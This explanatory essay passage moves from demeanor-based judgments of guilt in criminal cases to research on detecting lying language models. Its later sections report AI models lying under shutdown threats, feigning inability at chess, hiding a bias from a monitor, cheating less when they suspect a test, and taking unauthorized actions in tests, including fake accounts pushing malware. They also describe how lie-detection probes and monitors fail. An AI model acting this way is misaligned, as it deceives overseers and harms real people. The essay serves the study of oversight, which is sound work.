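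Memories of demeanor can change too. Cameron Todd Willingham's three daughters died in a house fire in Corsicana, Texas, in 1991. In *Trial by Fire* (2009), the journalist David Grann compared what witnesses said before and after investigators began to suspect arson. A neighbor who had first described Willingham as hysterical later suggested he could have gone back inside for the children. A police chaplain who had helped stop him from going back in came to feel that he had been in complete control of himself. Texas executed Willingham in 2004. Fire scientists have since rejected the evidence of arson, but no court has quashed his conviction. Whatever caused the fire, the changed accounts show that testimony about a suspect's grief may partly reflect what the witness has learned since.

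Jurors can also change their reading of a defendant's behavior. The Intercept (2022) interviewed a juror from Lucio's trial named Galvan. After learning more about the case, Galvan had come to think that in the same video Lucio looked less like a woman admitting to murder than a mother blaming herself.

A formal psychological test may not solve this problem. A Marshall Project article about Roberson (2025) discusses a checklist psychologists use to assess psychopathy. John Edens, a professor who has studied the checklist and worked for defense lawyers challenging it, says it makes testimony sound less subjective than it is, because an examiner's scores depend on what the examiner already knows or believes about the person. An examiner may score a father's flat manner as coldness if they think he killed his daughter, or as shock if they think she died of pneumonia.

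### Expectations about grief

In *Fishy-Looking Liars* (1992), Charles Bond and colleagues showed that observers tend to infer deception from odd behavior, such as staring or holding an arm in the air, even when the person is telling the truth. They proposed that observers suspect anyone who departs from what they consider normal. The experiments did not involve grief, but the calm and distressed performances that Ellison and Munro showed to mock jurors suggest that people judge emotion in a similar way.

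Innocent people grieve too differently for a person's display of grief to be useful in detecting guilt. In *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief*, George Bonanno and colleagues (2002) followed 205 older Americans from before a spouse's death until 18 months afterward. Nearly half had little depression at any stage. About one in six developed lasting depression after the death, and others became less depressed than they had been during the marriage. Losing a spouse in old age is very different from losing a small child, and the study measured depression over months rather than behavior in the first hours. But it doesn't support the idea that a bereaved person who seems composed must be hiding something.

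The cases also show how narrow the range of acceptable emotion can be. Observers thought Chamberlain and Roberson showed too little emotion and Deskovic too much. Suppose observers find 20% of innocent mourners too calm and another 20% too upset. If they suspect both groups, they will suspect 40% of innocent people, and this will help them catch the guilty only if more than 40% of guilty people also seem too calm or too upset. The share may be lower, because a killer who knows how people expect mourners to behave has a good reason to imitate them.

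Autistic people are especially likely to behave in ways others don't expect. Some make less eye contact, keep to their routines during a crisis, or seem unconcerned by it. However, The Marshall Project reports that no data show that autistic people are wrongly convicted more often than others. Someone whose manner arouses suspicion may still avoid conviction because they have an alibi or because a detective disregards the suspicion.

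### The behavioral interview

Some investigators learn to look for such signs systematically. The Reid technique, a widely taught American method of questioning suspects, has two stages. The first is the Behavior Analysis Interview, in which the investigator asks standard, non-accusatory questions, such as what should happen to the person who committed the crime. The investigator uses the suspect's answers and behavior to judge whether the suspect is lying. If the investigator thinks so, the second stage is an interrogation, in which the investigator asserts the suspect's guilt and tries to get a confession. An innocent suspect who is wrongly judged to be lying may therefore be interrogated as if guilty.

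The technique's manual links lying to gaze aversion, unnatural changes of posture and covering the mouth or eyes. According to Vrij and Fisher's *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior*, ordinary people and police officers gave similar answers to a questionnaire based on the interview. This suggests that much of the interview formalizes what people already believe. The manual's signs were also associated with worse judgments among both police officers and trained observers.

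The best evidence for the interview comes from a 1994 study by Frank Horvath, Brian Jayne and Joseph Buckley, the last two of whom worked for the Reid company. Trained evaluators watched 60 recorded interviews with real suspects and were right about 86% of the time when they reached a decision. But the researchers had conclusive independent proof of who was guilty in very few cases. They may have relied partly on confessions, and some suspects may have confessed because an interviewer had already decided they were lying.

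Vrij, Samantha Mann and Fisher avoided this problem in a 2006 experiment by deciding in advance who would take some money and lie about it. The liars and the honest volunteers differed in some of their behavior, but mostly in the opposite direction from what the method predicts. The volunteers had much less to fear than a murder suspect, but the result still means that the method needs better support than a field study in which researchers mostly didn't know who was lying.

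The manual tells investigators not to rely on any single sign, but to look for clusters of signs and changes from a person's normal behavior, and to allow for the person's intelligence, maturity and mental condition. Defenders can cite these warnings, but *Misconceptions About Nonverbal Cues to Deception* (Denault, 2020) argues that they do not make weak signs any stronger, and that they let teachers of such methods blame every mistake on an investigator who ignored a warning. Allowing for a suspect's condition also requires knowing about it, and nobody diagnosed Roberson's autism until 15 years after his trial.

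### Emergency calls

Tracy Harpster, an Ohio police officer, worked with Susan Adams, a former FBI instructor, to develop a newer method of judging guilt from the call that reports a death. They studied 100 emergency calls about homicides, half from people later found guilty and half from innocent callers, and published their conclusions in an FBI bulletin in 2008. Supposed signs of guilt include giving irrelevant details, being polite, accepting that the victim is dead and failing to ask for help at once. Some of these concern words rather than tone, but they rest on the same assumption as the judgments about Chamberlain and Roberson, that innocent people respond to a death in a predictable way.

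Harpster later taught the method to police and prosecutors. In 2022 the news organization ProPublica reported that they had used it in more than 100 cases, sometimes presenting it in court through officers who had taken his course. By then FBI researchers had tested the signs on other calls, found little support for most of them, and warned against using them in real investigations.

Signs that fit the first study's recordings may not fit others, a weakness Levine saw in formulas for detecting lies. Even a sign that really was linked to guilt would be less useful than the study suggests, because half of the study's callers were guilty. If a sign were twice as common among guilty callers as among innocent ones, but only 5% of the people reporting sudden deaths were guilty, then fewer than 10% of the callers who showed it would be guilty.

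### How often this happens

Nobody knows how many innocent people are in prison because someone mistook their way of grieving for a sign of guilt. The National Registry of Exonerations counts at least 41 people cleared after convictions based on shaken baby syndrome, according to Law360's *Top Texas Court Halts Execution In Shaken Baby Case*. That figure covers cases involving one medical diagnosis and does not measure how many of the 41 first came under suspicion because of their demeanor, or how many innocent people courts have never cleared.

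Well-known exonerations are also a poor sample for measuring how demeanor affects the outcome of a case. Journalists and defense lawyers look for a strange, memorable detail that might explain a wrongful conviction. Some guilty people have also seemed strangely calm, and some innocent people who seemed calm were never arrested. To estimate the effect, researchers would need records of how relatives behaved after many sudden deaths, made before anyone knew the cause. They would then have to compare what happened to relatives who behaved differently but had similar evidence against them.

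Investigators can limit the damage without waiting for that research. A pathologist needs a child's medical history and the parents' account of what happened, but doesn't need to know that the father made a sandwich or that the police have arrested him. If the pathologist reaches a conclusion before learning those details, that conclusion will at least be separate evidence.

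## Whether people can tell from text that a language model is lying

Someone who asks a chatbot a question has no face to watch and, apart from checking facts, can judge the answer only by its wording, including how firm it is, how long it is, and whether it addresses the question. A transcript would record all of this, so it is not demeanor in the courtroom sense. But wording can also make a speaker seem sincere, and people may trust a confident answer for the same poor reasons they trust someone who holds their gaze.

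### Lies, errors and roles

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and it is unclear what a language model believes, since it is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues use a workable test. They ask a model the same question five times while it acts as an ordinary helpful assistant with no reason to lie. If it answers consistently, they treat that answer as its belief and count a later statement that contradicts it as a lie.

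Suppose a model consistently answers that the 1969 Moon landing was real. It is lying if it tells a user the landing was faked because that answer will win it a game, but it is making an error if it gives the wrong date because it has the date wrong. It is harder to classify a model that calls the landing a fake after being told to play a conspiracy theorist. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because users see the same falsehood either way, but they accept that it is not a clear example of deception. The person who assigned the role knows what to expect, but a reader who never saw the instruction may be misled.

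Most experiments on whether people notice a language model's false statements use mistakes or lies told in an assigned role, because researchers can produce these on demand. The results may not apply to lies a model tells without being instructed to.

### A detective game with two chatbots

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) describe a game they ran for three days at a science festival in Italy. Each player read a short case file, then questioned two chatbots, labeled IA-1 and IA-2, knowing that one was allowed to deceive. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one of the three stories, someone had sent the festival's organizers an insulting message from an official email account. Under its instructions, one chatbot had sent the message and could lie about it, while the other had been busy with routine checks and always had to tell the truth. Each had to persuade the player to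 shut off the other.

Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions before choosing which to shut off. They found the deceptive chatbot in 235 of 415 completed games (56.6%). If the games were independent, the margin of error runs from about 52% to 61%, so players probably did slightly better than guessing.

Asking more questions did not help. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. In about two-thirds of games, players asked both chatbots much the same questions, which made no clear difference. They accused a chatbot outright in 37% of games and were right in 51% of those, compared with 60% of the others. They asked about a specific detail of the case, such as a time or an access log, in 43% of games and were right in 53% of those, compared with 60% of the others. Both gaps could be due to chance, so accusations and factual questions may not have done any harm, but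 there is no sign that they helped.

The factual questions failed because both chatbots had the facts in the case file, and players had no separate record to check the answers against, as a lawyer does when he compares a witness's account of when he left the office with the door log.

A few players tried a trick from an old riddle, in which one guard always lies and the other always tells the truth. Asking either guard what the other would say exposes the lie. The trick doesn't work on a chatbot that can choose when to lie, and the players who tried it were right 57% of the time.

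Players did worst in a story about a villain disguised as a superhero, where the deceptive chatbot had to keep up a false identity as well as a false alibi. They were right 46.7% of the time in that story and 59.9% of the time in the email story. The differences between stories may be due to chance.

### The signs that players missed

The deceptive chatbot did write differently. About 30% of its answers contained a hedge such as "perhaps" or "I don't remember", compared with 17% of the truthful chatbot's. It replied with questions to the player three times as often, and its answers averaged 71 words instead of 75. Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical formula on these features and the use of ellipses. It identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6% of the games not used in training. Even a player who always shut off the chatbot that wrote less would have been right 60.8% of the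 time.

The formula had an advantage over people because it could learn from hundreds of games with known answers, while players found out who had deceived them only after choosing. The chatbots' instructions may also have produced the strongest sign in the formula, which was answering a question with a question. In all three stories, the deceptive chatbot had instructions to divert the conversation if the player asked certain questions, such as how it had sent the email, while the truthful chatbot had instructions to explain anything it left out. Answering with a question is an obvious way to divert a conversation, so the formula may have detected that the chatbot was following this instruction rather than that it was lying.

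The stories were also fiction. No chatbot had sent any email, so the "truthful" one was reciting an alibi that someone had written for it. The game tests whether people can spot a character with orders to mislead them, which is slightly different from spotting a model that contradicts what it would normally say. The players were festival visitors, and nobody recorded their experience with chatbots. Candussio and colleagues warn that other models, languages and stories might give different results.

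### Comparing chatbots with human liars

The players' 56.6% is not directly comparable to the average of 54% for people judging other people, because a RogueAI player chose between two chatbots, while people in a typical experiment judge one statement at a time. The measure d′ puts both results on one scale.

A player choosing between two chatbots compares two impressions. If each impression varies with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them varies with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The formula for a two-way choice is therefore:

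d′ = √2 × (position of the share correct on the standard bell curve)

A share of 56.6% falls at position 0.167, and 1.41 × 0.167 = 0.24.

For people judging single statements, the hit rate of 47% and the false-alarm rate of 39% fall at positions −0.075 and −0.279, which gives a d′ of 0.20. (Bond and DePaulo's own average was 0.24. The figure here is lower because it starts from percentages that pool trusting and suspicious groups.)

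| Who judged | Task | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RogueAI players | Choose between two chatbots | 56.6% | 0.24 |
| Ordinary observers | Judge one person's statement | 54% | 0.20 |
| RogueAI formula | Choose between two chatbots | 75.6% | 0.98 |
| Programs trained on human lies | Judge one person's statement | 74% | 1.29 |

The last row assumes that the programs are equally accurate on lies and truths.

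People were about as poor at spotting the deceptive chatbot as they are at spotting human liars. With only 415 games, the players' true d′ could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.41, so the comparison can't show that either task is easier.

Most people who use a chatbot have no second chatbot to compare its answer with. With a d′ of 0.24 and no bias toward belief or disbelief, they would be right about 55% of the time. They would judge 55% of lies to be lies, but also 45% of truths, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the same as for an ordinary observer watching a person.

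### Signs of deception in other games

A sign of lying in one game may not be reliable in another. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 150 games of Werewolf that 12 language models played in Chinese. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the villagers try to identify them through discussion. The wolves hedged more than the villagers, as the deceptive chatbot did in RogueAI, but they also used more words that express certainty. Six models told to continue the same conversation also used more of these words as wolves pretending to be villagers than as ordinary villagers.

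Five language models then tried to tell wolves from villagers by reading single remarks. They were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three people also rated remarks without knowing the speaker's role, and gave wolves higher scores for explaining themselves too much. The researchers did not ask them to guess who was a wolf, so the study does not measure how well people detect wolves. The researchers also did not check whether any remark was true. Since wolves can state facts and villagers can be mistaken, they describe their results as signs of a role, not of lying.

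*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compares GPT-4o with people in Mafia, a similar game. GPT-4o played 35 games against copies of itself, and the researchers collected 28 games between people. Another model read each transcript and picked two players as the mafia. At least one pick was right in 52% of GPT-4o's games and 59% of the human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deceives better than people do, but their evidence is thin. A gap of that size could easily be chance in so few games, and GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words while people's averaged six. Human judges might also have guessed differently.

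*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models for lying in games of Twenty Questions, without asking anyone to judge how their answers sounded. Each model secretly chose an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear. After a few questions, the researchers made several copies of the conversation and asked about a different object in each. An honest model should answer yes in exactly one copy. If a model answered no in all of them, the researchers counted that as deception.

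None of the models denied every object when the instructions gave only the rules. When the instructions added that a losing model would be "immediately terminated and shut down", Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 26.7% of games and Qwen 3 in 42%, while GPT-4o never did. A model might also deny every object because it changed its object in each copy, which would break the rules in a different way.

A person reading one of those conversations would have had almost no chance of noticing the deception, because a false "no" looks the same as a true one. The researchers could detect it by comparing several answers, which is how sceptics want judges to test a witness.

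The effect of the shutdown threat also means that how often a model lies can change with its instructions. *DecepEval* (2026) found a similar effect in nine leading models across 28 professional scenarios, each with a neutral version and a version that encouraged deception. A model that rarely deceived in the neutral version could still be prone to deceive under pressure. A user's good experience with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how honest it will be when it has something to gain by lying.

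### Training on human approval

Many developers train language models using people's ratings of the models' answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second program called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people give high ratings to wrong answers that sound right, this training could make the language model more convincing without making it more accurate.

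In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a computer program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check it. The researchers compared people's judgments of the models before and after training.

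| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | All judgments mistaken, before | All judgments mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, ratings of general chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

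The models' answers became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than chance.

After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Before, their false evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and they might start an argument defending one answer and end it defending the other. One trained model made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, which led a reader to agree with its wrong answer. The programs they wrote also became harder to read, and often passed every test that the students wrote but failed others.

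Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that bugs in the training may explain much of this. On the reading task, the software cut the training passages so short that nearly nine in ten questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model was not given the passages. A language model trained this way can learn to write arguments that sound good, but not to give correct answers.

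The researchers fixed the second experiment in the table by giving both programs the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose to more than 70% during training, and they found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the reward model. They did not fix the other two experiments or repeat the tests on people.

The original team replied that it had limited the reward model deliberately, because real evaluators often have no time to check a long document. That is true of many evaluators, but it does not explain why the language model could not read the passage either.

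This dispute is about whether ordinary training makes models misleading. The repaired experiment suggests that it need not when the reward model has access to the relevant facts. The bugs do not change the finding that people who judged the finished models accepted most of the wrong answers in the reading task, even after using the full three minutes. But nobody established that the models knew the right answers, so the experiment tested how well people noticed errors rather than lies.

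### Deceptive explanations

People may also believe a false claim more readily when a chatbot gives reasons for it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this with 589 Americans in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). Participants rated from 1 to 5 how true news headlines seemed, saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their ratings. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw an explanation. The feedback was sometimes wrong, which participants learned only at the end.

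To get the deceptive explanations, the researchers gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a true headline and had it complete the sentence "This is false because…", or gave it a false headline and had it complete "This is true because…". The researchers chose the verdict, so the model did not decide to lie, but the participants read the kind of text that a lying model could produce.

A wrong verdict from the AI, without an explanation, raised ratings of false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered those of true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised ratings of false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered those of true ones by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not clearly less affected. According to the research team's own summary, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people who were confident in their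 knowledge of a topic were sometimes influenced more.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, but this may partly be because they measured persuasion by how far each rating moved. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down three after a deceptive one. If most people start closer to the truth, deceptive explanations can shift their ratings further.

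People were most clearly protected from being misled when an explanation did not logically support the verdict. Such explanations had less effect, so people were judging the content to some extent. A newer model would probably make fewer of these logical mistakes. The researchers also picked the most relevant explanations from a larger set, so their results are a better guide to how people respond to a skilled deceiver than to a typical chatbot error.

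Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, used newer models that had been told they could deceive, and sorted 3,360 of the models' arguments into eight deceptive strategies. One model argued that teenagers should have unrestricted access to AI companions and cited safety protocols that did not exist. In a study of 602 people, distorting information and exploiting uncertainty about the future were especially effective, mainly on people who initially held the opposite opinion. People who knew little about a topic changed their minds more.

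Ten other people described their thoughts aloud as they read. Some doubted particular details but still found the overall argument persuasive. A reader who notices one false statistic may therefore still be persuaded of the conclusion it supports.

### Confident wording and trust

Mock jurors tend to believe confident eyewitnesses, even mistaken ones, and readers seem to treat chatbots similarly. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research in which a confident, coherent style led people to overestimate a model's reliability. People also trusted answers that came with references, even when the model had invented them. Their trust usually fell once they checked the references and found them inaccurate.

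Developers could try to make a model sound only as confident as its accuracy justifies. Experiments in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) suggest that people rely on a model less when it sounds unsure, and that reliable expressions of doubt can make their decisions more accurate. But in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), 192 people answered difficult medical questions with a model's help, and seeing how uncertain the model was did not reliably make their own answers more accurate. It did change how much they relied on the model and how often they checked its answers. The questions may have been too hard for accuracy to improve.

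A model's expressions of doubt can help a reader guard against errors, but they are a poor way to detect lies. A model trying to deceive can sound as confident as it needs to. A RogueAI player who had learned to distrust hedging would suspect an honest chatbot that admitted it was unsure about a drug dose. Looking up the dose would protect the player whether the chatbot was lying or mistaken.

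## How far the findings about witnesses apply to AI systems

A company that lets an AI model work on its computers for days cannot check everything the model reports. It has to decide how far to trust the model, much as a court does with a witness. There are three main views of how the two problems compare.

One view is that people judge an AI system's sincerity about as poorly as they judge a witness's. Candussio and colleagues warn against assuming that a fluent chatbot is truthful, and the players in their detective game did little better than guessing. How much a model knows doesn't indicate how sincere it is either. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise say, found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

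Impressions of AI systems may be even less reliable than impressions of witnesses. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that training on people's ratings rewards answers they like, which are not always true. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers from models that had been trained this way. Few witnesses get comparable practice at being believed. Nervousness is a poor sign of lying in people, so its absence in models matters less than it might seem.

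The hopeful view is that developers can learn more about a model than a court can learn about a witness, because they can question the model thousands of times, compare copies of it and examine its internal workings. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, also from FAR.AI, argues for examining internal workings because monitoring only what a model writes has built-in limits. None of these methods relies on how sincere a model seems, so someone could hold the hopeful view and still think that people's impressions of chatbots are worthless.

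### Questioning a model many times

A witness remembers earlier questioning, but a model can start each conversation with no memory of the others, so researchers can ask it the same question under different conditions. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly confirmed a man's criminal conviction when asked in one format, but denied it when answering a member of the public as the family's spokesman.

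Repeating a test also reveals rare behavior. In a 2026 test with real internet access, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. A single run would have missed the problem about four times in five. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, testers have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 300 runs.

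However, a thousand copies of a model are not independent witnesses. If the model learned a wrong date in training, every copy will repeat it. This kind of comparison will also miss a lie that the model tells consistently.

### How researchers train a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for signs of lying inside the model. As a language model processes text, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. Researchers collect these lists while the model produces statements that they have labeled as lies or truths. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the weight for each number that best separates the two groups:

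score = (weight 1 × number 1) + (weight 2 × number 2) + … + a constant

A high score means the activations resemble those from the labeled lies. Researchers then test the probe on statements they did not use to train it.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six language models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They then trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart, using activations from different layers at the end of each argument. The probes' accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model.

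The best probes, on models trained to reason before answering, were more than 90% accurate. Accuracy was 70–80% on ordinary models with at least 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and no better than chance on the smallest models, which had 1.5 billion. Boxo and colleagues think larger models' longer lists of activations help the probes. Another possible reason is that small models more often lack the information to answer correctly, so more of their wrong answers are mistakes rather than lies.

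When lies are rare, probes can produce mostly false alarms, just as human observers can. If a probe classified 90% of lies and 90% of truths correctly, and one answer in 100 was a lie, only about 8% of the answers it flagged as lies would be lies.

The arguments were also unusual as lies, because the researchers had told the models which answer to defend. The researchers accept that this may not capture real deception.

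### Whether the examples are really lies

A probe's score is only as reliable as the labels it is based on. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have the clearly labeled examples they need. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

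Some apparent deception may be a habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One could test this by seeing whether the dog changes its behavior when the owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a model that learned to summarize loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model began describing the disfavored applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to hide its bias, or it might only have acquired a habit of criticizing some applicants.

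Role-play creates another problem, because a model told to play a liar may be following instructions without intending to mislead anyone. Instructions can also appear to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answer may be sincere.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving examined models that other researchers had trained to lie. They found that many of these models might not have believed their statements were false, so a detector that doesn't flag those statements as lies may be correct. The three researchers built 13 new models and used the reasoning each model wrote before answering to check its hidden beliefs.

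### Probes that track the wrong thing

In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing kinds of probe on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. At first, all the false answers came from models in character, and all the true ones came from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. Most of the probes did well, but they could have done so by recognizing the instructions instead of detecting falsehood.

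The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same role-play instructions. They also tested whether probes confuse honesty with obedience. In one example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The right answer, 13, appeared in round brackets, and a wrong one, 11, in square brackets.

The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each score is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true answer as more honest than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a probe that got every pair backwards would score 0.

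| What researchers trained the probe on | Different instructions | Same role-play instructions | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| About 130,000 true and false chat answers | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
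| New probe: simple facts, some with orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The earlier probes in the table mostly rated an obedient wrong answer as more honest than a disobedient right one. Models usually learn to be both honest and obedient, so the two traits appear together in most training examples, and a probe can learn to detect either one. Jurors make a similar mistake when they take a witness's confidence for accuracy.

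The last row is encouraging. The researchers trained the new probe on examples in which obeying meant giving a false answer, so it could not rely on obedience. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since its training was designed to solve that problem, but it also did best on the role-play answers. The researchers expect other misleading features to remain. On a different model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but only 0.17 on role-play.

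Other researchers have found similar failures. The research group EleutherAI reports that in a lie-detection contest, each of five probes got its answers significantly backwards on at least one unfamiliar set of examples. Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI* describes an early detector that reacted both when a model lied and when it only discussed how and why it would lie.

### Asking a model whether it lied

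A simpler approach is to show a model one of its own statements and ask whether it was a lie. In November 2025 Anthropic published a comparison of lie-detection techniques on a varied group of models that researchers had made dishonest. Its summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, reports that simple techniques did best. When researchers asked the models separately about their own statements, their answers scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on the scale used in the table. General training in honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%.

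This is much better than people do by reading. RogueAI players also chose between a deceptive chatbot and a truthful one, so their 56.6% corresponds to roughly 0.57 on the same scale, although the lies were different. But the technique works only while a model that lies in one conversation will admit it in another. According to the summary, the results suggest that consistent, strategic deception does not arise easily. A model that did deceive consistently would presumably also deny its lies in the second conversation.

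Hopkins and colleagues tried to improve on such questions by further training models to recognize their own lies. They collected about 200,000 examples, trained on half of the types of lie and tested on the rest. Scores rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model without the further training. Asking whether "the assistant" had lied worked better than asking "Did you lie?", perhaps because a model playing a part stays in character.

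Some of their examples may have been honest mistakes. In one test, a star marked a wrong answer to a multiple-choice science question. The model chose that answer and justified it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the model may have had no access to the real cause of its choice. If so, it was like a sincere witness with an unreliable memory, and a lie detector should not react to it.

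Developers might also use a detector to train models not to lie. *Avoiding AI Deception* found that this can make a model either honest or better at lying undetected. The training reduced deception when the detector caught a large share of lies, the training answers did not come from the model being trained, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original version.

### Models that suspect a test

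Some AI models can now recognize that they are being tested, much as witnesses know they are in court. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the new model used passwords or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The lower rate could reflect a real improvement or a better ability to recognize tests.

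Counting the suspicions a model voices may also miss unvoiced ones, so Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings as well. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the conversations it audited, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

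A small experiment suggests that some AI models cheat less when told that their behavior is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task.

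If the result holds more widely, it undermines the main advantage of questioning a model thousands of times. Ten thousand runs with the extra line would estimate the 7% very precisely, but a developer needs to know the 34%. Family judges face the same difficulty when they try to predict a parent's behaviour at home from their behaviour in the witness box.

### Records in place of documents

English judges increasingly test a witness's story against documents made at the time. For an AI system, the nearest equivalents are records of the commands it ran, the messages it sent and the files it changed.

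Grading software had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first suspected a fault in the software. The code provided such a record. It showed that the model had misreported the numbers it used, and the difference changed what the solution did.

The AISI incident shows a similar gap between words and conduct. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, describes how the model pressed a volunteer who maintained a real software project, writing "I don't think your warning is fair" while trying to spread malicious code. An honest contributor might have written the same sentence. Anthropic could work out what the model was doing because it had transcripts of the runs.

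Records are useful only if reviewers find the relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. Claude found no further incidents as serious. People could not have read 9.2 million transcripts, but a reviewer from the same family as the models under review may share some of their blind spots.

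A computer's log of a command deserves more trust than the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The log is like a bank statement, because it does not depend on the model's description of events. The reasoning is more like a note from one of the parties, which can be revealing but may leave out what mattered, as the model's reasoning did with the starred answer.

A record of what a model did may not show what it could have done. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' tests, a model found the winning chess move when its instructions described it as a strong player. When told it would be shut down for playing too well, it chose a worse move and stood by it. A record of the second game alone would show only a bad move. Detectors trained on other kinds of lies usually missed feigned inability, but those trained on a different example of it worked well on the chess moves.

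AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new and that researchers do not fully understand their limits. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Someone using a commercial chatbot also normally has less access to evidence than a party to a lawsuit. The user usually sees only the conversation, while the developer keeps the logs and controls who can examine the model's activations.
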